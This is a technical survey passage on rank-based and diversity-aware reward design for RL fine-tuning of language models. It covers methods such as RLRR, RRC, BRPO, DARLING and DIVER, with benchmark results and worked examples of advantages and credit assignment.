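| GRPO | 53.4% | 12.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| DAPO | 54.0% | 17.6% | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| RLRR, hybrid | 55.4% | 24.8% | 65.9% | 64.8% |
| RLRR, pure | 55.5% | 18.8% | 64.1% | 61.9% |

The ablations suggest that much of the gain doesn't come from judging quality. In one, Niu and colleagues kept correct answers above wrong ones but shuffled the order within each class. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks was 36.3% with GRPO, 37.5% with the shuffled order and 38.0% with the ranking model. The shuffled order therefore produced 1.2 points of the 1.7-point gain over GRPO.

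This is likely because clipping restores an absolute signal. In an all-correct group, the positive advantages remain and the negative ones shrink to almost nothing, so the update makes correct answers more likely on average, however they are ranked. In an all-wrong group the reverse happens, and wrong answers become less likely on average. GRPO gets no training signal from either kind of group.

The results for different group sizes fit this explanation. RLRR scored 1.0 point higher than GRPO with eight outputs per prompt, but the two tied at 55.4% with sixteen, where fewer groups are all correct or all wrong. But an absolute signal isn't enough by itself. When Niu and colleagues replaced the group mean with a fixed baseline, accuracy dropped for both methods and training became less stable.

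Removing the rule that correct answers come first lowered average accuracy from 47.1% to 45.7% on six benchmarks. Removing the length rule left accuracy about the same (47.2%) and made answers about 5% longer.

On writing tasks, where no checker exists, Niu and colleagues tested the effect of ranks separately from the effect of the model that produces them. Converting two existing reward models' scores to ranks raised a 1.7-billion-parameter policy's score on the WritingBench benchmark from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. Using their own ranking model instead raised the policy's score to 81.3. Most of that improvement must come from the ranking model itself, its training data or the way it reads responses side by side, because converting scores to ranks alone added less than two points.

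### RRC: ranks from pairwise verdicts

A ranking can also come from a judge that only compares two responses at a time. *UniCreative* (2026), which trains models for creative writing, argues that such comparisons are closer to human intuition than scores are, and less prone to rewarding length. The judge is often a *generative reward model*, a language model that writes out its reasoning and then names the better response.

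GRPO needs a numerical score for each response, usually the probability that the judge assigns to its verdict. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RRC* that this works badly when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning has already settled the verdict. For a related judge that rates one response at a time, they found that 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, so the scores barely distinguish one good response from another.

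Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC) counts wins instead of using the probabilities. The judge compares every pair of responses in a group, and each response's reward is proportional to the number of others it beats. A group of eight requires 28 comparisons, and a group of sixteen 120. The judge can also vote several times on each pair.

Pairwise verdicts can contradict each other. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair of three responses and prefers A to B by 7 votes to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. Each response then has one win, so all three earn the same reward. RRC resolves such cycles with a version of the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes:

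| Ranking | Votes contradicted |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 |
| C, A, B | 10 |
| B, C, A | 12 |

Searching every ranking is slow for large groups, so RRC instead accepts the most lopsided result first (A over B), then the next (B over C), and discards any result that would complete a cycle (C over A). The rewards for A, B and C are then proportional to 2, 1 and 0.

Wang and colleagues found that removing this repair lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval2, a chat benchmark, by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter judge. The repair needs several votes per pair to work well. With only one vote per pair, the three rankings that break the cycle at a single point contradict the same number of votes, so choosing between them is arbitrary. A cycle may also mean that the responses are equally good, in which case the repaired ranking creates a false difference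 between them.

With the 8-billion-parameter judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy won 35.8% of its AlpacaEval2 comparisons when the reward was the verdict's probability, 38.7% when it was the win count, and 40.0% with eight votes per pair. Training took 10.5, 13.2 and 15.2 hours, respectively.

To check whether the extra judging alone explained the gain, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judge calls as RRC. With the smaller judge, the probability method's win rate was 32.8% using majority votes and 30.1% using averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4% for win counts. This rules out the extra judging as the main explanation. It doesn't show that using ranks caused the gain, because the probability method compares each response with a single reference response, whereas RRC compares it with seven siblings.

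Within a single group, win counts do not preserve the size of quality differences. Wang and colleagues also claim that they do, reasoning that a much better response beats more competitors. But if the judge is consistent, five responses always have 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether their quality is 9, 8, 7, 6 and 0 or 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. The repair step produces the same even spacing when the judge is inconsistent. The difference between two responses' win counts shows how many responses in the group rank between them, which depends on what else the policy sampled.

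### BRPO: one random opponent

Comparing all pairs is expensive, so Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a single opponent in *Writing-Zero*. Their algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), works as follows:

1. Sample a group of outputs and pick one at random as the reference.
2. Have a pairwise judge compare the outputs with the reference.
3. Give an output an advantage of +1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise.
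4. Discard the group if the average is above 0.6 or below −0.6.

The last step removes groups whose reference was unusually strong or weak. For example, if the reference in the group of five is the output that scored 0, the other four all get +1 and the policy learns nothing about their order.

BRPO's advantage is a noisy estimate of an output's rank. In the same group, the output that scored 8 beats three of its four possible opponents, so its average advantage is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 1, 0, −0.5 and −1 for the others. All five averages are half of GOPO's advantages. This calculation ignores the filter and the cases where an output is drawn as its own reference. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) uses a similar scheme to train a storytelling model, but gives the reference a reward of 0.

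Jia and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter base model with BRPO and compared it with one trained with GRPO on an ordinary reward model. On their own writing test, the BRPO model scored 3.84 and the GRPO model scored 2.83. The GRPO model scored higher on WritingBench, 8.87 to 8.29, but they attribute this to a flaw in the benchmark, since some of that model's responses had degenerated into gibberish.

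Human evaluators saw a smaller difference. Among models already trained on writing examples, evaluators preferred BRPO's output in 28 cases and GRPO's in 18, and rated the two equal in 120. That gap could easily be due to chance. The experiment also changed the judge and the reward rule together, so it can't show which change mattered.

### What ranks leave out

The strongest reason to use ranks is that they protect against outliers and unstable scales. But a far better output gets no more reward than a slightly better one. In two groups scored 9, 8, 7, 6, 0 and 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, the best output gets the same reward, although it leads the worst by 9 points in the first group and 4 in the second.

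The policy therefore learns to win comparisons often rather than to raise its average score, as in the earlier example of safe and risky responses. But outliers are sometimes the most important information. If the output that scored 0 contains dangerous medical advice, a trainer may want a penalty that reflects how bad that output is.

Ranking also exaggerates small differences between outputs. Scores of 7.02, 7.01, 7.00, 6.99 and 6.98 get GOPO advantages from 2 to −2, even if the differences are pure noise. GRPO has the same problem because it divides by the group's tiny standard deviation, which gives advantages from 1.41 to −1.41. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, so its advantages run from 0.02 to −0.02. Switching from GRPO to ranks therefore adds little harm in such a group, but switching from Dr. GRPO could add a lot.

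Ranks also don't help when the order is wrong. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, points out that GRPO already depends on the reward model's ordering within the group, and that an inverted pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction. With ranks, inverting two neighbours always shifts each of their advantages by a full step, 4/(G − 1) in GOPO, however close their scores were. Ranks therefore suit a judge that orders outputs well but scales its scores badly, and are a poor choice when the judge can't tell similar outputs apart, unless it is allowed to declare ties.

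Rank rewards have a constant mean, as mean-subtracted rewards do, so plotting the mean reward during training can't show progress. Without ties, GOPO's advantages always average 0, RLRR's pure reward averages 0.5, and a response in a group of eight beats an average of 3.5 of the other seven, however good the policy is. The hybrid reward is an exception because its mean rises with the share of correct answers.

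Choi and colleagues track progress by plotting the reward model's raw scores, which are still available because GOPO discards them only when it computes the advantage. A pairwise judge produces no comparable score, so Jia and colleagues trained a second reward model just to monitor BRPO. One can also measure the win rate against a fixed opponent.

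## Rewarding outputs that differ from the rest of their group

Averages and ranks compare only scores, so they treat eight copies of one good joke the same as eight different jokes of equal quality. A *diversity reward* rewards an output for differing from the other outputs in its group. Trainers nearly always combine it with a quality score, because gibberish would also be rewarded for being different.

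### How training on quality narrows the outputs

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO and a reward model for quality to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on 10,000 user prompts. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 32% to 49%. On NoveltyBench, which samples several answers to each open-ended prompt and counts how many differ in meaning, the average number of distinct answers fell from 5.28 to 2.08. A measure of varied wording, based on four-word sequences, fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%, so it would not have shown most of the loss of distinct answers.

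Part of the cause is that a policy samples its common answers more often, so training reinforces them more often. Suppose a policy solves a problem with method A 60% of the time and with method B 10% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the expected reward is 0.7. If each option also has its own logit, which sets its probability relative to the others, the average push on that logit is the option's probability times the gap between its reward and the expected reward. This is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for method A and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for method B. Both methods gain at the expense of wrong answers, but A gains faster, so the ratio of A to B rises above its initial 6 to 1 even though the checker scores them equally.

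*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general case that maximising expected reward is enough to cause this collapse. Other factors, such as a flawed reward model or a badly chosen penalty for drifting from the starting model, may contribute, but they don't explain why the collapse persists under careful tuning.

Losing diversity matters most to someone who draws many samples. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct, and *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) links drops in pass@k during training to this loss of diversity. For example, He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, used GRPO to train a model to write formal proofs. Training raised the model's success rate with up to 16 attempts per theorem but lowered it with hundreds of attempts.

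### Multiplying quality by the share of different siblings

Li and colleagues propose Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), which changes GRPO's reward as follows:

1. Sample a group of outputs (eight in their experiments) and score the quality of each.
2. Use a classifier to decide which outputs are equivalent in meaning, and put equivalent outputs in the same cluster.
3. For each output, compute the share of its siblings that fall outside its cluster.
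4. Multiply the output's quality by that share.
5. Subtract the group's mean from each product to get the advantages.

The classifier for chat was trained on pairs of responses that people had labelled as equivalent or different. In the paper's example, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its share is 2/3. The remaining two each differ from all the others, so their share is 1. If all four jokes had a quality of 6, GRPO on quality alone would give each an advantage of 0, and the group would provide no training signal. With quality multiplied by share, the rewards would be 4, 4, 6 and 6, and the advantages −1, −1, +1 and +1.

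DARLING kept the 8-billion-parameter model about as varied as it was before training, and made a 70-billion-parameter model more varied:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | ArenaHard creative writing win rate | EQ-Bench creative writing rating | NoveltyBench distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
| 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |
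| 70B, before training | 44.6% | 17.7% | 737 | 2.95 |
| 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 1531 | 4.26 |

DARLING's higher quality comes partly from the diversity term and partly from dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When Li and colleagues dropped that division from ordinary GRPO, the 8B model reached 52.6% on AlpacaEval and 68.1% on ArenaHard's creative prompts. This change alone produced more than half of DARLING's gain on AlpacaEval and nearly all of its gain on ArenaHard's creative prompts. But the model gave only 2.28 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, so most of DARLING's gain in diversity depends on the diversity term. On ArenaHard's hard prompts, DARLING scored 31.1% and GRPO 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

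Multiplication also makes the reward depend on the zero point of the quality scale, which is arbitrary in a reward model. With scores of 106 instead of 6, the jokes would earn about 71, 71, 106 and 106, and a one-point difference in quality would hardly matter next to the 35-point gap. With scores of −6, the rewards would be −4, −4, −6 and −6, and the policy would learn to repeat the joke about bugs.

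Adding the two terms avoids this, but the trainer must then choose how much weight to give each. Li and colleagues standardised both terms before adding them. With addition, the 8B model won 53.2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons and gave 5.23 distinct answers, compared with 55.2% and 5.49 with multiplication. On ArenaHard's creative prompts, addition was slightly ahead, 69.2% to 68.8%. They chose multiplication mainly for its simplicity.

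The choice between multiplying and adding matters more when a checker marks answers right or wrong. Multiplying then acts as a *correctness gate*, a rule that gives the bonus only to outputs that pass a quality check. A wrong answer is marked 0, so its reward is 0 however unusual it is, whereas adding would reward it for being unusual.

For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on pairs of solutions that a language model had labelled. With a 4-billion-parameter model, DARLING beat GRPO by an average of 3.5 percentage points in pass@1 and 7.6 points in pass@128 across four competition benchmarks. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.9 and 10.2 points. The gains were largest on HMMT, the hardest of the four, where the smaller model's pass@128 rose from 26.7% to 39.2%. The classifier seems essential, since a version that instead counted unshared four-word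 sequences did worse than GRPO in pass@1.

A later test by another group was less favourable. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with DARLING as a baseline for their own method and sampled 64 responses to each NoveltyBench prompt. DARLING raised the average quality score from 90.5 to 93.6, but the number of distinct clusters rose only from 18.1 to 20.5, which is within the margin of error. The test did not include a model trained on quality alone, so DARLING may still have prevented a fall like the one from 5.28 to 2.08.

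They also trained a model with a different reward, each response's quality multiplied by its average embedding distance from the other responses in its group. An *embedding* represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. This model produced 37.1 clusters, but its quality fell to 87.5. It tended to answer in terse fragments, whereas the DARLING model wrote long, heavily formatted answers.

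Image generators lose variety in the same way. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues cluster the images generated from one caption and adjust each image's bonus according to the size of its cluster. At matched quality, their method increased semantic diversity by 13% to 18%. The method also constrains the early stages of image generation more tightly, so the bonus may not account for the whole increase.

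### Dividing the advantage by cluster size

DARLING's classifier compares meaning, but two solutions to a maths problem can differ in many details and still use the same strategy. For x² − 5x + 6 = 0, one solution might apply the quadratic formula and write out every step, and another might apply it and simplify at once. Factoring the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 is a different strategy. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) aim to reward only differences in strategy, using *uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning*.

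A language model larger than the policy reads the problem and all eight solutions together, and groups the solutions by high-level strategy. The trainer computes GRPO advantages from correctness as usual, then multiplies each one by

w = 1/f^α

where f is the number of solutions in the cluster and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0 the method is ordinary GRPO, and with α = 1 a cluster of five shares the credit that a single solution would get.

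Consider a group of eight in which five correct solutions use one strategy, one correct solution uses another, and two are wrong. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so GRPO gives each correct solution an advantage of 0.577 and each wrong one −1.732. These sum to zero. With α = 1, the weighted advantages depend on how the wrong solutions cluster, because f counts them too:

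| Strategies of the two wrong solutions | Common correct (each of 5) | Rare correct | Wrong (each of 2) | Sum over the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses its own | 0.115 | 0.577 | −1.732 | −2.31 |
| Both use the same third strategy | 0.115 | 0.577 | −0.866 | −0.58 |
| Both use the common strategy | 0.082 | 0.577 | −0.247 | +0.49 |
| Both use the rare strategy | 0.115 | 0.192 | −0.577 | −0.38 |

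The weighted advantages no longer sum to zero. A negative sum makes the sampled solutions less likely on balance and moves probability to solutions that the policy did not sample. This could partly explain why, in the paper, the randomness of the policy's token choices fell steadily under GRPO but stayed higher and more stable with the weighting.

The table also shows a drawback of the method, which is that it discourages failed experiments more than routine mistakes. A wrong solution with its own strategy gets seven times the penalty of a wrong solution that uses the common strategy. And if the policy has only begun to learn a rare strategy, failed attempts at it enlarge the cluster and reduce the credit for the one success. Counting only correct solutions in f would fix this second problem, but not the heavier penalty for unusual wrong solutions.

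DARLING rewards the same group differently. If the wrong solutions use their own strategies, each common correct solution differs from three of its seven siblings and earns 3/7, the rare correct one earns 1, and the wrong ones earn 0. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.393 gives advantages of 0.036, 0.607 and −0.393, respectively.

The two methods differ most when all eight solutions are correct. Every GRPO advantage is then zero and stays zero when multiplied by a weight, so uniqueness-aware training gets no signal from the group. DARLING still gets one because it multiplies before it subtracts the mean. If seven solutions share a strategy, their advantages are −0.107 each and the eighth solution's is +0.75. The update therefore makes seven correct solutions less likely, which uniqueness weighting can never do because its weights are always positive. *DSDR* (2026) also uses a diversity term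 on correct solutions to get a signal from groups where every solution is correct.

Hu, Wang and colleagues summarise their results with AUC@K, the average height of the pass@k curve from k = 1 to k = K. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the values were:

| Benchmark | Before training, K = 64 | GRPO, K = 64 | Uniqueness-aware, K = 64 | Before training, K = 256 | GRPO, K = 256 | Uniqueness-aware, K = 256 |
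|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, maths | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
| Medical cases | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

At K = 256, GRPO left the model worse than before training on three of the four benchmarks. Uniqueness weighting removed that loss, but it only tied with the untrained model on Humanity's Last Exam. On the medical cases, it beat GRPO by 0.004. With Qwen3-8B at K = 64, uniqueness weighting scored 0.217 on the maths questions from Humanity's Last Exam, against 0.190 for GRPO and 0.201 for DAPO. On physics, it scored 0.365, against 0.345 for GRPO and 0.361 for DAPO.

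Hu, Wang and colleagues checked whether the policy had learned more strategies by collecting human solutions to 20 AIME problems and counting how many of the human strategies appeared among 32 samples. The trained model covered more strategies than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other sixteen. On one geometry problem, coverage rose from two of five strategies to all five. They didn't include a model trained with GRPO in this comparison, so we can't tell whether the gains came from the weighting or from training in general.

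The judge also slows training. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reimplements the method with a compressed 32-billion-parameter judge and reports 7.6 seconds per training step, compared with 4.7 for GRPO.

### Dividing the reward by similarity

Comparing outputs with embeddings takes much less compute than using a judge. *DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) embeds each solution with a small model and divides its reward by the sum of its cosine similarities to all solutions in the group, including its similarity of 1 to itself. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The extra work lengthens a training step by about 6%.

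They argue for dividing because the policy gradient weights each output by how often the policy produces it. If the total similarity measures how crowded an output's neighbourhood is, dividing by it cancels that weighting, and rare correct solutions count as much as common ones. With perfect cancellation, training would maximise the sum of log π(y | x) over the correct solutions. For two correct solutions with probabilities a and 1 − a, log a + log(1 − a) is largest at a = 1/2, so the policy would produce both equally often.

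How close training gets to this depends on the embedding. In the group of eight from the previous example, suppose solutions with the same strategy have a similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs have 0.7. Each common correct solution then has a total similarity of 1 + 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.7 = 6.7, and the rare one has 1 + 7 × 0.7 = 5.9. The rare solution earns only 14% more reward than a common one, whereas under DARLING it earns 2.3 times as much. If all solutions to a problem have nearly the same embedding, the correction almost disappears.

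The embedding may also separate outputs by style. Chen and colleagues illustrate the need for their method with two correct solutions that got nearly the same reward, 2.78 and 2.86. One is written like someone thinking aloud, with corrections along the way, while the other sets out its notation and ends with a check of the answer. A trainer who wants new strategies might not regard these as different.

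DRA-GRPO raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five maths benchmarks from 54.8% to 56.7%. Added to Dr. GRPO, it raised the average from 56.0% to 58.2%. Almost all of the GRPO gain comes from two small benchmarks, with the model solving two more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 and one more of the 40 on AMC 2023. Its score rose by 0.2 points on MATH-500 and did not change on Minerva or OlympiadBench. On Qwen3-4B, the average gains were 0.9 points with GRPO and 0.8 with Dr. GRPO. All of these are single-attempt accuracies, so they don't show whether the policy kept a wider range of solutions.

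Small differences between embeddings can also be noise. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) rewards each response for its distance from the centre of its subgroup's embeddings, and sets the reward to zero for the whole subgroup if the responses are too close together.

### Using low probability as a sign of difference

The policy's own probabilities offer a measure that needs no extra model. The *unlikeliness reward* of He and colleagues sorts a group's outputs by how probable the policy considers them and reduces the reward of the more probable correct ones:

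reward = correctness × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G)

The most probable output has the lowest rank and loses about a quarter of its reward, while the least probable loses almost nothing. Wrong outputs still receive zero. He and colleagues continue to skip groups that are all correct or all wrong, so the penalty alone never causes an update.

They chose this measure because rare solutions matter most for pass@k at large k. If training raises a success probability from 50% to 60%, pass@1 rises by 10 points and pass@512 stays at essentially 100%. If it raises the probability from 1/512 to 1.2/512, pass@1 rises by 0.04 points and pass@512 by 6.7. But He and colleagues found that GRPO almost never raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs. They call this *rank bias* and suspect that it comes from the optimiser, since GRPO's objective doesn't favour likely proofs.

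The experiments trained a theorem prover on 9,600 statements in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and sampled 32 attempts per statement. The unlikeliness reward substantially raised the success rate when the prover had many attempts, but slightly lowered it when the prover had only one or two (pass@1 and pass@2). The number of unique proofs fell at first and then recovered, whereas it kept falling under the other variants.

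Making two updates per batch instead of one helped almost as much as the unlikeliness reward. During one pass through the training statements, the untrained model solved 7,707, GRPO solved 7,860, GRPO with the unlikeliness reward solved 8,023, GRPO with two updates solved 8,008, and GRPO with both changes solved 8,065. The second update helps because GRPO limits how far a batch can raise an output's probability. Likely proofs reach that limit first, so the rest of the update goes to unlikely ones. Making two updates also doubles the time spent on them, from about 70 to 140 seconds per batch. All three variants used a stronger penalty than plain GRPO for drifting from the starting model, but that penalty alone brought little improvement over the untrained model.

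In a larger run, the model trained with the combined recipe performed about as well as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, an existing GRPO-trained prover. On miniF2F, a standard set of theorems, it proved 50.6% with 128 attempts and the older model proved 51.2%. On held-out statements from the training source, it proved 88.8% and the older model proved 87.5%.

Low probability is a weak sign of a new idea, because an odd phrasing of the usual solution is also improbable. Longer responses also tend to be improbable, because their probability is a product over more tokens. In Li and colleagues' comparison on chat, the 8B model produced 2.08 distinct answers with GRPO, 3.53 with the unlikeliness reward, and 5.49 with DARLING. The unlikeliness reward also lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 48.7% to 45.6%.

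### Adding a bonus to correct answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, add a diversity bonus to the reward instead of multiplying the reward by diversity. Their method, DIVER, can measure diversity in two ways. *Textual diversity* is one minus the average overlap in word sequences between a solution and each of the others in its group. *Equational diversity* is the share of a solution's formulas that appear in none of the others. The bonus is the chosen measure multiplied by a weight λ, which shrinks during training. DIVER caps the bonus and gives it only to correct solutions.

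Hu, Zhang and colleagues claim that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged for any λ. They base this on *potential-based reward shaping*, which assigns a value to every stage of a task and rewards the agent with the change in value at each step. Suppose a solution's diversity is 0 at the start, then 0.3, 0.5 and finally 0.8. Ignoring discounting, the rewards are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to the final diversity of 0.8.

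The usual guarantee that shaping rewards won't change the best policy requires them to add up to the same total for every solution, for example because the value returns to zero at the end. DIVER's total still includes the final diversity, so it acts as an ordinary diversity bonus and can change the best policy. With λ = 2 and no correctness gate, a correct but repetitive solution with diversity 0.1 would score 1.2, while a wrong but unusual one with diversity 0.9 would score 1.8.

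The paper's own ablation supports this. When Hu, Zhang and colleagues gave the bonus to all solutions, or only to wrong ones, test accuracy fell sharply and the solutions became extremely long. Giving it only to correct solutions prevented this. With this gate, the bonus can still change which correct solution gets the highest reward, but a wrong solution can't score higher than a correct one.

On six maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.3% with textual diversity, 43.0% with equational diversity and 43.1% with both, compared with 40.7% for GRPO with DAPO's looser limit on unlikely tokens and 41.8% for a method that keeps token choices random. With textual diversity, the model scored below GRPO on Minerva (27.9% against 28.7%) but above it on average across three benchmarks outside mathematics (58.4% against 55.2%). DIVER's pass@32 on AIME 2025 was 50.0%, 6.7 points above the method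 that keeps token choices random, which is a difference of two problems out of 30.

### Different wording or different strategies

The measures disagree most about a solution that repeats a sibling's strategy in other words:

| Method | What counts as different | Effect of rewording the same solution |
|---|---|---|
| DARLING | A classifier puts the outputs in different clusters | None, if the classifier matches them |
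| Uniqueness-aware | A judge finds different high-level strategies | None, if the judge recognises the strategy |
| DRA-GRPO | The embeddings are far apart | Some extra reward if the embedding moves away from its siblings |
| Unlikeliness reward | The policy gives the output a low probability | Extra reward if the new wording is less probable |
| DIVER, textual | The outputs share few word sequences | Extra reward |
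| DIVER, equational | The output contains formulas that no sibling has | Extra reward if it writes out different steps |

In the earlier example, writing out √(25 − 24) in the quadratic formula would count towards equational diversity if no sibling had written that step.

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tests whether such rewards preserve different approaches to maths problems. It compares several diversity-aware methods with GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, using a language model as a judge to group the solutions by approach. Every trained model covered fewer approaches than the model before training, and none of the diversity-aware methods kept significantly more of them than GRPO. Both findings held with a second judge, and each judge agreed with human annotators 85% of the time. The number of approaches kept falling as training went on, with or without a diversity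 reward.

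## Rewarding a whole group and dividing the credit

Sometimes a trainer's goal applies to a group of outputs rather than to each one. The trainer may want the outputs to be varied, at least one of them to be correct, or their frequencies to match a target. The trainer can easily score the group as a whole, but the policy gradient requires a number for each output, so the trainer must also decide how to divide the group's score among its members.

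### Shared scores and marginal contributions

The simplest division gives every member the value of the whole group, V(S). This produces the right update on average, but it fails in GRPO because equal rewards give every member an advantage of zero. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports a gradient of exactly zero at every step of a pilot run with such a reward. Sampling several groups per prompt and comparing their scores restores a signal, but it takes more samples. The signal is also noisy, because an output that added nothing gets the same credit as the one that made the group succeed.

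The alternative is to pay each output its *marginal contribution*, the group's value with the output minus its value without it:

credit for y = V(S) − V(S without y)

The second term doesn't depend on y, so subtracting it changes the noise but not the expected update, whatever V measures.

Among the four programming jokes, two of which play on "bug", five of the six pairs differ, so the share of pairs that differ, V, is 5/6. Removing either bug joke raises V to 1, because all the remaining pairs differ, so each bug joke's credit is 5/6 − 1 = −1/6. Removing either of the other jokes lowers V to 2/3, so each of those jokes' credit is 5/6 − 2/3 = +1/6.

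### Why an output's own distance is enough

Many diversity rewards skip this calculation and score each output by its average distance from the others in its group. For one common measure of group diversity, the two methods are equivalent.

Let d(y, y′) be a symmetric distance between two outputs, and let the group's value be the average of d over all pairs. The outputs are independent samples from π, so the expected value is

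J = Σ π(y) π(y′) d(y, y′)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of possible outputs. Differentiating the product gives two sums, one with ∇π(y) and one with ∇π(y′). They are equal because d is symmetric, so

∇J = 2 Σ ∇π(y) π(y′) d(y, y′)

Now suppose each output earns only its own mean distance from its siblings. On average, y earns Σ π(y′) d(y, y′), with the sum over y′. The average update per output is then

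Σ ∇π(y) π(y′) d(y, y′) = ½ ∇J

This is half the gradient of expected diversity, so it points in the same direction. The missing half is y's effect on its siblings' distances, which by symmetry equals its effect on its own distances. Doubling the learning rate makes up for the missing half. Arabi and colleagues prove the special case in which d is 0 for identical answers and 1 for different ones.

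Marginal contributions lead to the same rule. If m is an output's mean distance from its siblings and D is the group's average pairwise distance, a little algebra gives

marginal contribution = 2(m − D)/(G − 2)

D is also the average of the members' values of m. Using mean distance as the reward and subtracting the group's mean therefore gives each member its marginal contribution, up to a constant. This needs at least three outputs, because the two members of a pair have the same mean distance and both get zero after the subtraction.

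### What changes when quality multiplies distance

The proof relies on symmetry, and multiplying an output's distance by its own quality, as DARLING does, breaks it. Suppose a policy can tell joke A, with quality 3, or joke B, with quality 1, and tells A with probability a. The distance is 1 between different jokes and 0 between identical ones. On average, A earns 3(1 − a) and B earns a. Training raises a until the two are equal, at a = 0.75. But the group's average of quality times distance is

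3a(1 − a) + a(1 − a) = 4a(1 − a)

which is highest at a = 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the rule keeps making A more likely while the group's value falls. Each B makes the A's around it more distinctive, which is worth a lot because A is good, and B gets no credit for it.

Giving that credit could be worse than withholding it. A wrong answer also makes its correct siblings more distinctive, so an exact division of this group value would reward wrong answers for being different, whereas DARLING gives them nothing. To get the half-gradient result without rewarding wrong answers, a trainer can make the value symmetric again by defining a pair's value as the product of *both* outputs' qualities and the distance between them. An output then earns its own quality times the average of its siblings' quality-weighted distances, and a wrong answer neither earns credit nor adds to any other output's credit.

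*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to rewrite worked solutions in a form closer to what another model would produce itself, so that fine-tuning on the rewrites causes less forgetting. It also leaves failed outputs out of the comparison, giving a diversity reward only to rewrites that pass a correctness check. Each one's reward is its marginal contribution to the average pairwise distance. Negative contributions are set to zero, so a slightly redundant rewrite gets the same reward as a near-copy, and the reward no longer corresponds exactly to the gradient of group diversity.

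### Training for one success in k attempts

Pass@k is a group value of a different kind, equal to 1 if any of k outputs is correct and 0 otherwise. If a trainer has sampled n outputs and c of them are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. The fraction is the share of these subsets that contain only wrong answers. With n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4, there are 70 subsets of four, and 15 of them come entirely from the six wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 15/70 = 0.786. Plugging the observed success rate of 25% into 1 − (1 − p)⁴ would give only 0.684, because that formula is biased when p is itself an estimate.

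Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, turn this value into advantages in three successive ways:

1. Split the samples into separate sets of k, score each set 1 or 0, standardise the scores, and give every member its set's advantage.
2. Draw many overlapping sets at random from the same samples, and add up the advantages of the sets each output belongs to.
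3. Calculate the result of using every possible set, which removes the randomness of the draw.

The first way wastes a lot of information. If two of eight outputs are correct and the trainer splits the eight into two sets of four, the correct ones land in different sets four times in seven. Both sets then score 1, so there is no signal. Otherwise the correct outputs land in the same set, and the two wrong answers in that set get the same positive advantage as the correct ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, overlapping sets drawn from 32 samples performed better than separate sets from 32 samples, and about as well on pass@k as separate sets from 128.

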